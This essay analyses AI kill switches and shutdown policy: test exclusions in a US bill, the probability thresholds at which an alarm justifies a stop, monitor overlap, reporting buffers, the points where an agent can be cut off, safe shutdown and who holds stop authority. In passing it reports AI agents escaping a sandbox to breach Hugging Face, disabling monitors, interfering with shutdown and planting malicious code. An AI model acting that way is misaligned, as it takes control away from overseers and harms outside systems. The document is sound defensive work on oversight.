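Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still treated the question as open in late November, when the bill was in committee. The article raises another doubt, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and the breach began with a model that OpenAI had not released. This may matter less than the testing exclusion, because availability to third parties is part of the bill's definition of a covered company, and OpenAI would probably meet that requirement through its other models. A version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the breach.

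An exclusion for tests is reasonable in itself. Red-teamers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and without an exclusion, a company that caught its model disabling a monitor during a test would have to report an incident it could have avoided reporting by not testing. A narrower exclusion, covering only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment, could protect honest testing without exempting escapes. Under that wording, the exclusion would have ended on 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet, three days before they first broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not know about the escape at the time, so the wording alone would not have stopped the agents.

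Drafters should also say whether training counts as testing. Two months before the breach, an agent in an OpenAI training run had tried to break through the software-download service to reach the internet. Nobody was testing that agent for dangerous abilities, but the developer could plausibly describe a training run as structured and controlled.

### How much evidence a stop needs

A needless stop can also do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause may injure the riders. A trigger therefore has to balance unnecessary stops against missed emergencies, and a simple calculation helps find that balance.

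Let p be the chance that an alarm is real and L the loss at stake if it is. Let r be the share of that loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. If people let the system run, the expected loss is p × L. If they stop it, they expect to lose p × (1 − r) × L, the part that the stop comes too late to prevent, and they also pay C whether or not the alarm was real. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

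p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which a stop is worthwhile:

p* = C / (rL)

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Dangerous sessions are so rare that even this seemingly very accurate monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

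An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real can still justify a stop. Suppose that stopping a session costs $100 in lost work and customer annoyance, and prevents $500,000 of damage if the alarm is real. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds $100 divided by $500,000, or 0.02%, and 0.9% is 45 times that. If the company stops about 1,010 flagged sessions, nine of them with real alarms, it loses about $101,000 and prevents $4.5 million of damage.

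Suppose stopping the whole service costs $10 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the alarm is real, because a dangerous agent could spread to systems that other customers use. The threshold is then a 2% chance that the alarm is real, and one alarm is not enough evidence to reach it.

Suppose a second monitor, with the same accuracy but unrelated errors, checks the flagged sessions. It flags 90% of the 9 dangerous ones, or about 8, and 0.1% of the 1,000 harmless ones, or about 1. When both monitors flag a session, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 89%.

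| What to stop | Cost of stopping (C) | Loss prevented if the alarm is real (rL) | Probability needed (p*) | After one alarm (0.9%) | After two independent alarms (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | $100 | $500,000 | 0.02% | Stop | Stop |
| The whole service | $10 million | $500 million | 2% | Keep running | Stop |

The same alarm can be strong enough evidence to stop one session but too weak to stop the whole service. A policy whose only test is whether an alarm is "credible" does not account for this difference. The company can stop the session immediately and look for more evidence before taking broader action.

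### When two alarms are really one

The probability rises from 0.9% to 89% only if the monitors make different mistakes. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it will flag the same 1,009 sessions, and the probability will stay at 0.9% however many copies the company adds. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 8 real alarms remain alongside 500 false ones, and the probability is only 1.6%, which is still too low to stop the service. In this example, two alarms justify a service-wide stop only if the second monitor repeats fewer than about 400 of the 1,000 false alarms.

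This kind of overlap is likely when one company builds all the monitors. In *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to work on OpenAI's monitoring wrote that different models, including older ones, check each agent's record several times. The discussion also raised the possibility that small models trained on the outputs of larger models inherit those models' faults. Older models may reduce the overlap, but they probably share training data and design choices with the newer ones.

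Two different kinds of evidence are usually better than two similar monitors. A network log that shows an agent contacting a forbidden server has little in common with a language model's assessment that the agent's reasoning looks deceptive, so the two are less likely to be wrong about the same harmless session. But a single cause can still set off both alarms. If an engineer accidentally gives an agent an impossible task, the agent may write strange reasoning and try unusual connections. Before writing a rule that relies on two alarms, a company should measure this overlap by running its monitors on sessions that people have already judged harmless and counting how often they flag the same ones.

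### What the calculation leaves open

L, the possible loss, is the hardest number to estimate. Companies can estimate the cost of a stolen database, but there is no agreed figure for a catastrophe, and a large enough guess will justify a stop on very weak evidence. Suppose a company puts the possible loss at $2 trillion and expects a stop to prevent half of it. If the stop costs $10 million, the threshold for stopping the service falls to 0.001%, which is the share of sessions in the example that are dangerous before any alarm sounds. With a slightly higher estimate of the loss, the company would never run the service.

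A company should therefore settle its estimates of L in advance, when nobody is under pressure. Otherwise, responders can justify either continuing or stopping a test by assuming a small or a huge loss. The OpenAI staff who let ExploitGym continue on 27 June may have assumed that the sandbox would hold, which would have made the loss at stake look small. A fixed rule that treats any agent scanning the network as a potential escape would not have left that judgement to them.

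The value of r falls with time. If the company in the example waits ten minutes for its second monitor, and the delay halves the damage that a stop can still prevent, the threshold for stopping the service doubles to 4%. Two independent alarms are still easily enough to meet that threshold, so the wait is worthwhile. But if the agent can finish its work within those ten minutes, r falls to zero and a stop is useless however strong the evidence. Fast-moving harms therefore need triggers that fire on weak evidence, or automatic stops that don't wait for a person.

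C depends on how long the stop lasts, so a company that can restart quickly can afford to stop on weaker evidence.

### Why reporting should start earlier

Telling a senior colleague about a worrying result is far less disruptive than any stop, so by the same reasoning it should require much less evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this principle to a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause.

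She gives three occasions for a report: at regular intervals, such as quarterly; whenever the project's effective compute increases by a set amount; and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Combining the three helps because a quarterly report may come too late if training suddenly speeds up, and a list of abilities cannot include one that nobody foresaw.

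The buffer matters because developers test only from time to time and abilities can appear suddenly. Suppose a project must pause when a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and scores can rise by up to 15 points between tests. If staff must report any score of 45 or higher, they will always do so at least one test before the model reaches 60. If they must report only scores of 55 or higher, a model could go from 54 to 69 between tests, and the people in charge would learn about the danger only when they already had to pause.

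Developers that test less often need a wider buffer. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy at the time called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase.

Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework, proposed in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings below "red lines" for unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release.

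The AI Kill Switch Act has no such buffer. A covered incident triggers both a company's duty to report and the secretary's power to order a stop. The bill does direct the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict their systems when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But it doesn't require companies to report that risk, so the government might not hear about it in time.

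Its 15-day deadline is also long compared with those in the other rules that Zhang and colleagues describe. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so even a report that met California's 24-hour deadline could have come after the worst was over.

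Legal deadlines therefore can't replace fast reporting inside a company. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### Vague triggers and precise ones

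A vague trigger, such as "serious signs of misalignment", can cover events that nobody predicted. But it leaves the decision to whoever is on duty, who may hesitate to interrupt valuable work or spend an hour debating what "serious" means. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the labs' capability thresholds were often vague. When she wrote, Anthropic had not specified which abilities would place a model in its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years.

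Precise triggers are faster to apply, but dangerous events can fall just outside them, as with the bill's thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million. Developers can also game them. A developer whose policy depends on one set of test questions can train its safeguards to block those questions without blocking similar ones. It could also divide one large failure into several smaller incidents, each below the reporting threshold.

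The Chinese framework combines the two approaches. One of its red lines is the broad danger of "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names specific benchmarks for measuring whether a model has reached that line. If a model passes the benchmarks but still gives real help with a weapon, the broad wording shows that the developer has missed the point of the rule.

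OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders has a broad trigger but an exact deadline for pausing. The monitors look for loosely defined behaviour such as deception or sabotage. The rule amounts to a very low p*, because even a small remaining doubt requires a pause. Such a low threshold makes sense for an internal test, where a pause wastes some computing time and delays research, but it would be much harder to defend for a service that hospitals rely on.

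A kill-switch clause can combine precise and broad triggers. A short list of precise events, such as an agent disabling its monitor or reaching a forbidden network, should require that the agent be stopped immediately. A broader clause should allow staff to stop anything that looks equally dangerous, even if it is not on the list. The list reduces hesitation in the cases that drafters can foresee. Staff would still make mistakes under the broad clause, but they could not use a gap in the list as a reason to do nothing.

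### Too many alarms or too few

In the invented example, a reviewer will see about 111 false alarms for every real one. If each review takes ten minutes, the 1,009 alarms take about 168 hours. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without looking closely. This alarm fatigue can make a sensitive monitor less useful than its test results suggest.

Making the monitor more sensitive costs money even if nobody gets tired. Suppose the company adjusts it to catch 99% of dangerous sessions, which also makes it wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. The adjustment adds about 9,000 false alarms, which cost $900,000 in stopped sessions, and catches on average only 0.9 more dangerous sessions, which saves $450,000. The company should judge the extra alarms on their own, and about 0.01% of those are real, which is below the 0.02% needed to stop a session. Judging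 all of the roughly 10,000 alarms together would miss this, because about 0.1% of them are real, which is still above the threshold.

The dangers of a high alarm threshold are harder to see than those of a low one. A monitor that rarely raises an alarm keeps its reviewers alert, but its owner cannot easily tell whether the system is safe or the monitor is missing problems.

OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents illustrate this. The company monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. A small team could carefully review that many alerts, which come to fewer than seven a day. The rate is also much lower than in the invented example, where one session in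 a thousand raises an alarm.

OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't be used to detect events that both they and the monitor missed. Coverage was a larger problem, because OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding and not on research workloads, where the Hugging Face breach began, according to its technical report.

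OpenAI now plans to extend monitoring to every workload in which a model can use tools, which will probably bring more alarms, including more false ones. It is also building software that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, so that agents would not keep running because a reviewer was tired or absent. When a stop causes little disruption, a company can go further and let the monitor stop the session first, with a person checking afterwards whether it should resume. Reviewers would then have time to read each case properly, and a slow review would delay the customer instead of giving a dangerous agent more time to act.

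## What has to be shut off, and can the shutdown itself do harm?

An agent consists of several programs, often running on different companies' machines, so people can stop it at several points. For example, a hospital might use an agent to reorder medicines. A language model in the developer's data centre generates the orders, and a program on the hospital's server passes them to suppliers, stock records and a payment system. If the agent started ordering a hundred times the usual amount of a drug, someone could intervene at any of the points in the table, which are listed from narrowest to widest.

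| Where people stop it | What ends | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The model's answer to that request | The session, in which the agent can ask again in other words |
| One session | The current run of the agent's program | Orders already sent, scheduled jobs, other sessions |
| The agent's credentials | Its access to the accounts they open | The program, the model and any login that staff overlooked |
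| Its network access | New messages to and from the outside | Programs on the local machine |
| The user account | All the hospital's sessions with that developer | The hospital's own program, which may switch to another developer's model |
| The model's serving | The developer's answers to every customer | Customers' programs, other models, copies that others hold |
| The computing hardware | Everything on those machines, including unrelated work | Copies in other data centres |

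Developers already stop single requests routinely. Perez describes how Anthropic used classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, in Claude Fable 5 to divert questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model while the session continued. This disrupts very little, but it catches only what the classifier detects, and a user can split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless.

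Ending the session closes the agent's program on the hospital's server, but supervising software may restart it. Companies often use such software to restart important programs after a crash. Unless staff change its settings, it will also restart a program they closed on purpose.

Revoking credentials removes the agent's access to accounts if staff find them all. An open login can survive a password change, so a hospital that changes only the password may leave the agent inside its ordering system. Cutting the network stops new orders and, if the model runs elsewhere, disconnects the program from the model. But a script the agent has already written can still delete files on the local machine.

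Wider stops affect more people who did nothing wrong. Suspending the hospital's account would also disable an assistant that summarises patients' notes, if it runs on the same account. Cutting the power at one data centre might only move the work to another. The Indian Express (2026) points out that AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve work through an outage. Some experts want off switches built into the chips, but redesigning chips without making them slower could take years.

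Some models have interfered with shutdown in contrived tests, so a stop at any of these points must use controls that the model cannot change.

### What a stop cannot call back

When the hospital's agent orders a drug, the supplier's computer stores its own copy of the order in a queue. Shutting down the agent doesn't remove that copy, so someone has to send a cancellation that arrives before the supplier ships the drug. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

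A very thorough shutdown can make the agent's orders harder to cancel. If staff revoke every credential the agent used, they may lose the only login that can withdraw its orders. The hospital should keep a separate staff login for cancellations and store a log of every order somewhere the agent cannot alter it. It can also hold unusually large orders for an hour before sending them, so staff have time to cancel them.

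Sometimes only the person who receives an agent's output can still prevent the harm. During a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code past a software project's maintainers. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve it, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests, so the agent could reach a stranger without escaping from anything.

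Published weights are the extreme case because anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot remotely disable existing copies and usually has no list of who holds them. People can also alter a copy and pass it on under another name.

The remaining options are to stop individual copies through whoever owns the machines, or to ask other download sites to remove the files. Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found none directed at those sites. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives up the power to stop the model, and nobody else has clearly taken on the job of stopping it.

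### Preparing the cut-off points

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the NCSC's instruction that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. The organisation needs quick controls over the agent's process, its network access and its link to the model.

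These controls work only if the organisation has set up its systems to support them. The NCSC recommends running the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which lets staff cut one connection without bringing down the rest. It also wants each agent to have its own identity. If ten agents and a pharmacist share a login, the hospital cannot lock out one agent without locking out the pharmacist.

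Credentials should have the shortest workable lifetime, so that any that staff overlook in an emergency soon stop working. The advice also covers proxies, which relay requests between the agent and the outside world. A proxy can add the credential to each request without showing it to the agent, and staff can withdraw access at the proxy.

The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network at all, where the model runs on the organisation's own machines. The strictest level protects outsiders best, but it leaves no outside connection to cut in an emergency. The agent and the model can keep working together inside the building, so staff need a direct way to stop the model.

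The advice includes naming the people responsible for each agent's activity. Organisations may also want to run early experiments in office hours, when more staff are watching, and should make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. That would have helped Hugging Face trace the July intrusion. In a separate statement about the recent incidents, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said developers and users need clear plans for responding and cannot rely on detection after the fact.

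An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide what "immediately" means for each agent and whether an instant halt is safe. Ten seconds may be fast enough for an agent that drafts letters but far too slow for one that trades shares.

### Stopping without causing an accident

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and heavy moving parts coast to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so that the machine can hold its position or resume quickly. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

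The same choice arises with software. Picture an agent that is moving 10,000 patient records to a new database when an alarm sounds after 6,000:

- Category 0: staff end the program and cut its access at once. Doctors may find some patients in the old system, others in the new one and one record half-written.
- Category 1: the program accepts no new instructions from the model. It completes or reverses the record in progress, notes where it stopped, then shuts down and gives up its access, all within perhaps 30 seconds.
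- Category 2: the program pauses but keeps its memory and logins, and can resume within seconds if the alarm was false.

A category 2 stop suits a doubtful alarm about a careless agent. If the agent may be hostile, or an attacker may control it, a category 2 stop is risky because it leaves the agent's logins in place. A category 1 stop is safer, but the conventional program must clean up without the model, because otherwise the suspect model can issue commands for another 30 seconds. If staff no longer trust the program either, they have to use a category 0 stop and repair the records later.

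Databases can limit the damage from a shutdown by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Perez notes that many deployed agents still lack such safeguards and cannot roll back what they did.

A legal order can also allow a controlled stop where an immediate one would be dangerous. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing.

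Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the disaster the shutdown is meant to prevent. The running process controls heat, pressure and reacting material, so cutting the power without checking their state can lead to an explosion or a toxic release. Engineers therefore set the order of a shutdown in advance. When a reading crosses a limit, separate safety controllers close valves until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

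AI services that control equipment need a similar plan. If staff cut off an agent that manages the pumps in a waterworks, each pump may keep its last setting while a tank overflows. Staff should hand the pumps to a conventional controller or a person before or as they cut the agent off. Designers can also borrow the loss-of-signal rule. The agent's permission to adjust a pump could lapse every minute unless a separate system renewed it, and the conventional controller would take over when the permission lapsed. The agent would then lose control of the pumps even if the stop command never arrived, but an ordinary network fault would sometimes stop an agent that was working properly.

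Even a well-ordered stop does not restore what the agent has already damaged. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. People halt the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

A stopped system may also start again. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Anyone who suspends an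 agent should check what is keeping it stopped. A temporary block that expires overnight, or restart software that nobody switched off, could restart it.

When a train stops, the danger often comes from other trains on the same track, because a following train can hit it unless signals hold that train back. A modern passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

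Passengers also need to know that someone has heard the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, people in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

Shutting down one AI service can overload others when its customers switch to them. In a hypothetical market, one provider handles 40% of all requests and two rivals handle 30% each. If the largest shuts down and its customers divide evenly between the rivals, each rival's load rises by two thirds, from 30% to 50% of all requests. A rival without that much spare capacity will slow down or fail. Customers' programs often resend requests that get no answer, which makes the overload worse.

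If the danger allows, a provider can cut customers off in groups and warn its rivals. It should at least tell customers that the shutdown is deliberate and roughly how long it will last, or they may improvise as the passengers did.

### When a hospital depends on the model

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt firms' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to face greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both work for firms that sell security products, but the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models supports their concern. Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, so an order meant to keep the model from foreign nationals also took it from people using it to protect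 computer systems.

Derek Bambauer, a law professor quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, raises the same objection to kill switches in general. AI can find and fix insecure code, and a shutdown could interrupt that work when an attack makes it valuable. These objections are reasons to keep stops narrow and prepare for wide ones, but they are weak reasons to have no switch, since a hospital that cannot cope with a deliberate stop could not cope with an ordinary outage either.

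Organisations can avoid much of the problem by depending less on agents. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies advise using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this advice would lose little in a shutdown. Hospitals, banks and utilities that want more from agents need a fallback. Guccione suggests they start by listing each model they use, the processes it is used in, and the data and systems it connects to.

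One option is to keep the previous model installed and send customers' requests to it after withdrawing the new one, much as Anthropic once promised in its safety policy. This works only if the earlier model lacks the fault. Switching models does not help if the same trick defeats the safeguards of both, or if intruders control the provider's servers, because then no model on them is safe. The provider also needs enough spare hardware to handle the traffic.

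The hospital has to test the older model with its own software before an emergency, because the older model might write a dose in a format that the pharmacy system misreads, or miss a drug interaction that the newer one would catch.

A replacement model should not automatically take over a stopped agent's work. If the customer's program passes on the full session record, the new model may find a half-finished plan and continue it. The risk is greatest when customers' programs are set to switch to another company's model whenever one stops responding. This setting can keep a hospital working through an outage, but it also gives a rogue agent a new model seconds after the provider has cut it off. Providers could send a distinct message when they stop an agent for safety reasons, and customers could set their programs to pause the agent when they receive that message and to switch models only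 in an ordinary outage.

For the most critical work, the last fallback is people. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients by urgency needs nurses who still do it by hand often enough to do it well. That practice costs money even when the model is working normally, but it makes a shutdown less harmful, so the hospital can turn the model off on weaker evidence of a problem.

Few lawmakers have addressed the harm a shutdown could do. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighed such harm.

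### How to show that the switch works

The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and published the results in July 2026. According to ITPro, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from such a finding. Some of the untested switches may work, but their owners have no good way of knowing.

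A basic drill needs only a harmless test agent, which could send one dummy order a second to a dummy supplier. Staff would then trigger the stop and measure how long orders keep arriving. They should separately time how long the alarm takes to reach a person, how long that person takes to decide, and how long the command takes to reach every server. If the decision takes 20 minutes, cutting the command's delivery time from 45 seconds to 10 will hardly help. Staff should also repeat the drill at night, with the usual expert away, and with one of the cut-off points deliberately broken.

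A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a shutdown is reliable. If a stop fails with probability f, the chance that it works in all n independent drills is (1 − f)ⁿ. After 20 successes out of 20, a failure rate as high as 14% is still consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. A company can test an automated cut-off that often, perhaps with every software update, but it can't practically run that many drills of a shutdown that requires waking an engineer at night.

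Drills with people are still necessary, because staff can misread a genuine alarm. In 2014, the control system at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, raised high-pressure alarms. The operators blamed a long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the pipes, but the real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. A drill that starts by telling an engineer to press the button would not have revealed that staff could misread the alarms.

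A company that designs its own drills may also make them too easy. Gulf News calls for independent tests of whether staff can identify a problem, contain it and restore services safely. In September, California's governor asked experts to advise on independent checks of emergency shutoffs. Outside testers should choose when to run a drill and which agent to test. They should also check the receiving systems for orders that arrived after the stop, since the company's dashboard might miss them.

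The switch needs protection too, because an attacker might want to disable it or press it. In 2017, investigators found malware, now known as Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker who took over an AI company's switch could leave a dangerous agent running, or cut off every hospital that uses the service.

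Stop commands are especially easy to abuse if the agent decides whether to obey them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should instead go to conventional software that runs outside the agent and can check the sender's identity.

The kill-switch software should run on separate machines with separate logins. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over one of the company's own services, and they could have reached a switch that ran on it. The separate login must also work when the company's normal login system is down, since an attack might disable both the service and the way staff usually log in.

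There is little public evidence about how the labs test their switches. In a review of 30 deployed agents that Perez cites, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and most developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features. Anthropic no longer promises to rehearse its emergency procedures, though it may still do so. The June withdrawal showed that Anthropic could cut off two models for all their users, but this is weak evidence that a lab could stop a single agent in time once the agent has reached other companies' systems.

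## Who may stop the system, and who may start it again?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI labs have ways to shut down their systems, The Indian Express (2026) reported. It is less clear who inside a lab may do so, since five of the seven developers' halt clauses compared earlier do not name anyone with that authority.

A lab could give the power to any employee, to a duty officer, to senior management or the board, or to an automatic system.

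| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Seconds, if no permission is needed | Often sees odd behaviour first, but may not know that it belongs to a planned test | Fears blame for delaying colleagues | Highest, with many people and many accounts that an attacker could steal |
| Duty officer | Minutes, if awake and reachable | Can read alarms, but knows little about each experiment | Stopping is part of the job, though frequent false stops look bad | Few people to vet, but one person can be deceived |
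| Senior management or board | Hours, or days for a full board | Knows the wider stakes, but gets technical facts second-hand | Answers for revenue and launch dates | Few can abuse it; they are more likely to refuse a stop that is needed |
| Automatic system | Seconds to minutes after detection | Detects only what its designers prepared it for | None of its own; its settings reflect its owners' priorities | False alarms, tampering, or an attacker who sets it off |

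At OpenAI, deciding to stop a model takes much longer than stopping it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. The company's 30-minute rule for responders starts only after that alert, so a stop could come an hour after detection even if everyone met the targets. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's central system for halting research stops a model within 35 seconds of the order.

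OpenAI's Control Room gives each research job an identifier. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer, and Control Room denies it if someone has stopped the job. An automated monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software reuses recent permissions. If Control Room fails, every request to a model fails too. This prevents an agent from escaping a stop by disabling the switch, but it also means an attacker could halt all of OpenAI's research by crashing Control Room.

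People can respond quickly too. When a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together for the most serious alerts. It did not specify in its August post who decides if the teams disagree, so each team could wait for another to act. A policy should name one officer per shift to decide.

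### Letting any employee stop a run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AGI project, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would tell a single point of contact, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while they held it, because a very persuasive model might convince them not to stop it. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

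Leaders could also order a stop, since they may be the first to learn of some dangers, such as a foreign government's alarm at the project's progress. She gives this power to the US president. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so a remote switch would be impossible and even the president's order would go through the contact.

She does not say whether the contact may refuse. If the contact may, the employee has only a right to ask, and the decision falls to someone who knows less about the model. A clause should therefore require the contact to carry out any stop instruction from an entitled employee, and a later review should judge whether the stop was justified. The clause should also name a deputy, because otherwise no employee could stop the system while the contact was asleep.

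If everyone can halt the system immediately, an insider could sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker alternative, in which employees submit pause requests and the compliance or risk-monitoring team reviews them within a short period. This may be too slow if people could lose control quickly, and she cites the speculative possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. In her view, immediate authority for everyone is therefore the most cautious policy, and requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage.

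A short time limit on each halt reduces the harm from abuse. Suppose 1,000 people hold the power and ten of them each abuse it once a year. If every halt lasts an hour, the project loses ten hours out of 8,760, or about 0.1% of its time. The real loss would be somewhat larger, because a training run may have to go back to its last saved state. A saboteur could also order a new halt every hour, so the rule could require a second employee's agreement if somebody orders another halt soon after an unfounded one.

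In the Hugging Face breach, the agents took hours to gain control of the servers, so a pause request answered within 15 minutes would have been fast enough. But the responders who reviewed the alarm on 27 June advised that the test could continue. The request would have gone to similar people, who might have made the same mistake.

### Stop cords, stop-work rights and an unused button

Anyone on a Toyota production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety may pull a cord, the Andon cable, to stop production while people deal with the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a precedent, and it shows that a company can trust its most junior workers with an expensive stop. But a car factory is an easier case than an AI lab, because the worker can often see the defect and colleagues can check it on the spot. An engineer who reads something strange in an agent's reasoning may need hours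 to learn whether it matters, and may see so few such cases that stopping never becomes routine.

Stop-work authority, common in construction and manufacturing, lets employees refuse hazardous work without punishment. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld this protection for workers who reasonably fear death or serious injury. A worker who turns out to be wrong about the danger is still protected if the fear was reasonable. But the right covers only a person's own work. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it doesn't let an employee halt a whole project, and an agent will keep running after the engineer watching it walks out. The people in danger may also be strangers rather than the employee.

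Formal authority may not be enough if junior staff are afraid to use it. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, aviation adopted Crew Resource Management, which includes training junior crew members to be assertive. Hastings-Woodhouse cites simulations and real accidents in which the cause was often a failure to warn superiors.

The escalator death described earlier, at Davis station near Boston, complicates the case for giving everyone a stop button. Two riders tried to help by briefly pulling at the trapped man before moving on, according to Perez, but neither used the button. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so such widespread inaction is unusual.

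Lab staff know their systems far better than passengers know an escalator, and their employer can train them. But the danger is harder to recognise, and a researcher who stops a training run risks more than a passenger who annoys a few strangers, because she may delay the work of the people who decide on her promotion. One escalator accident cannot predict what she would do, but it is a good reason to practise using the stop and to give somebody on each shift a duty to use it, since people who merely have permission may leave it to others.

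### Protecting the person who stops, and checking who it is

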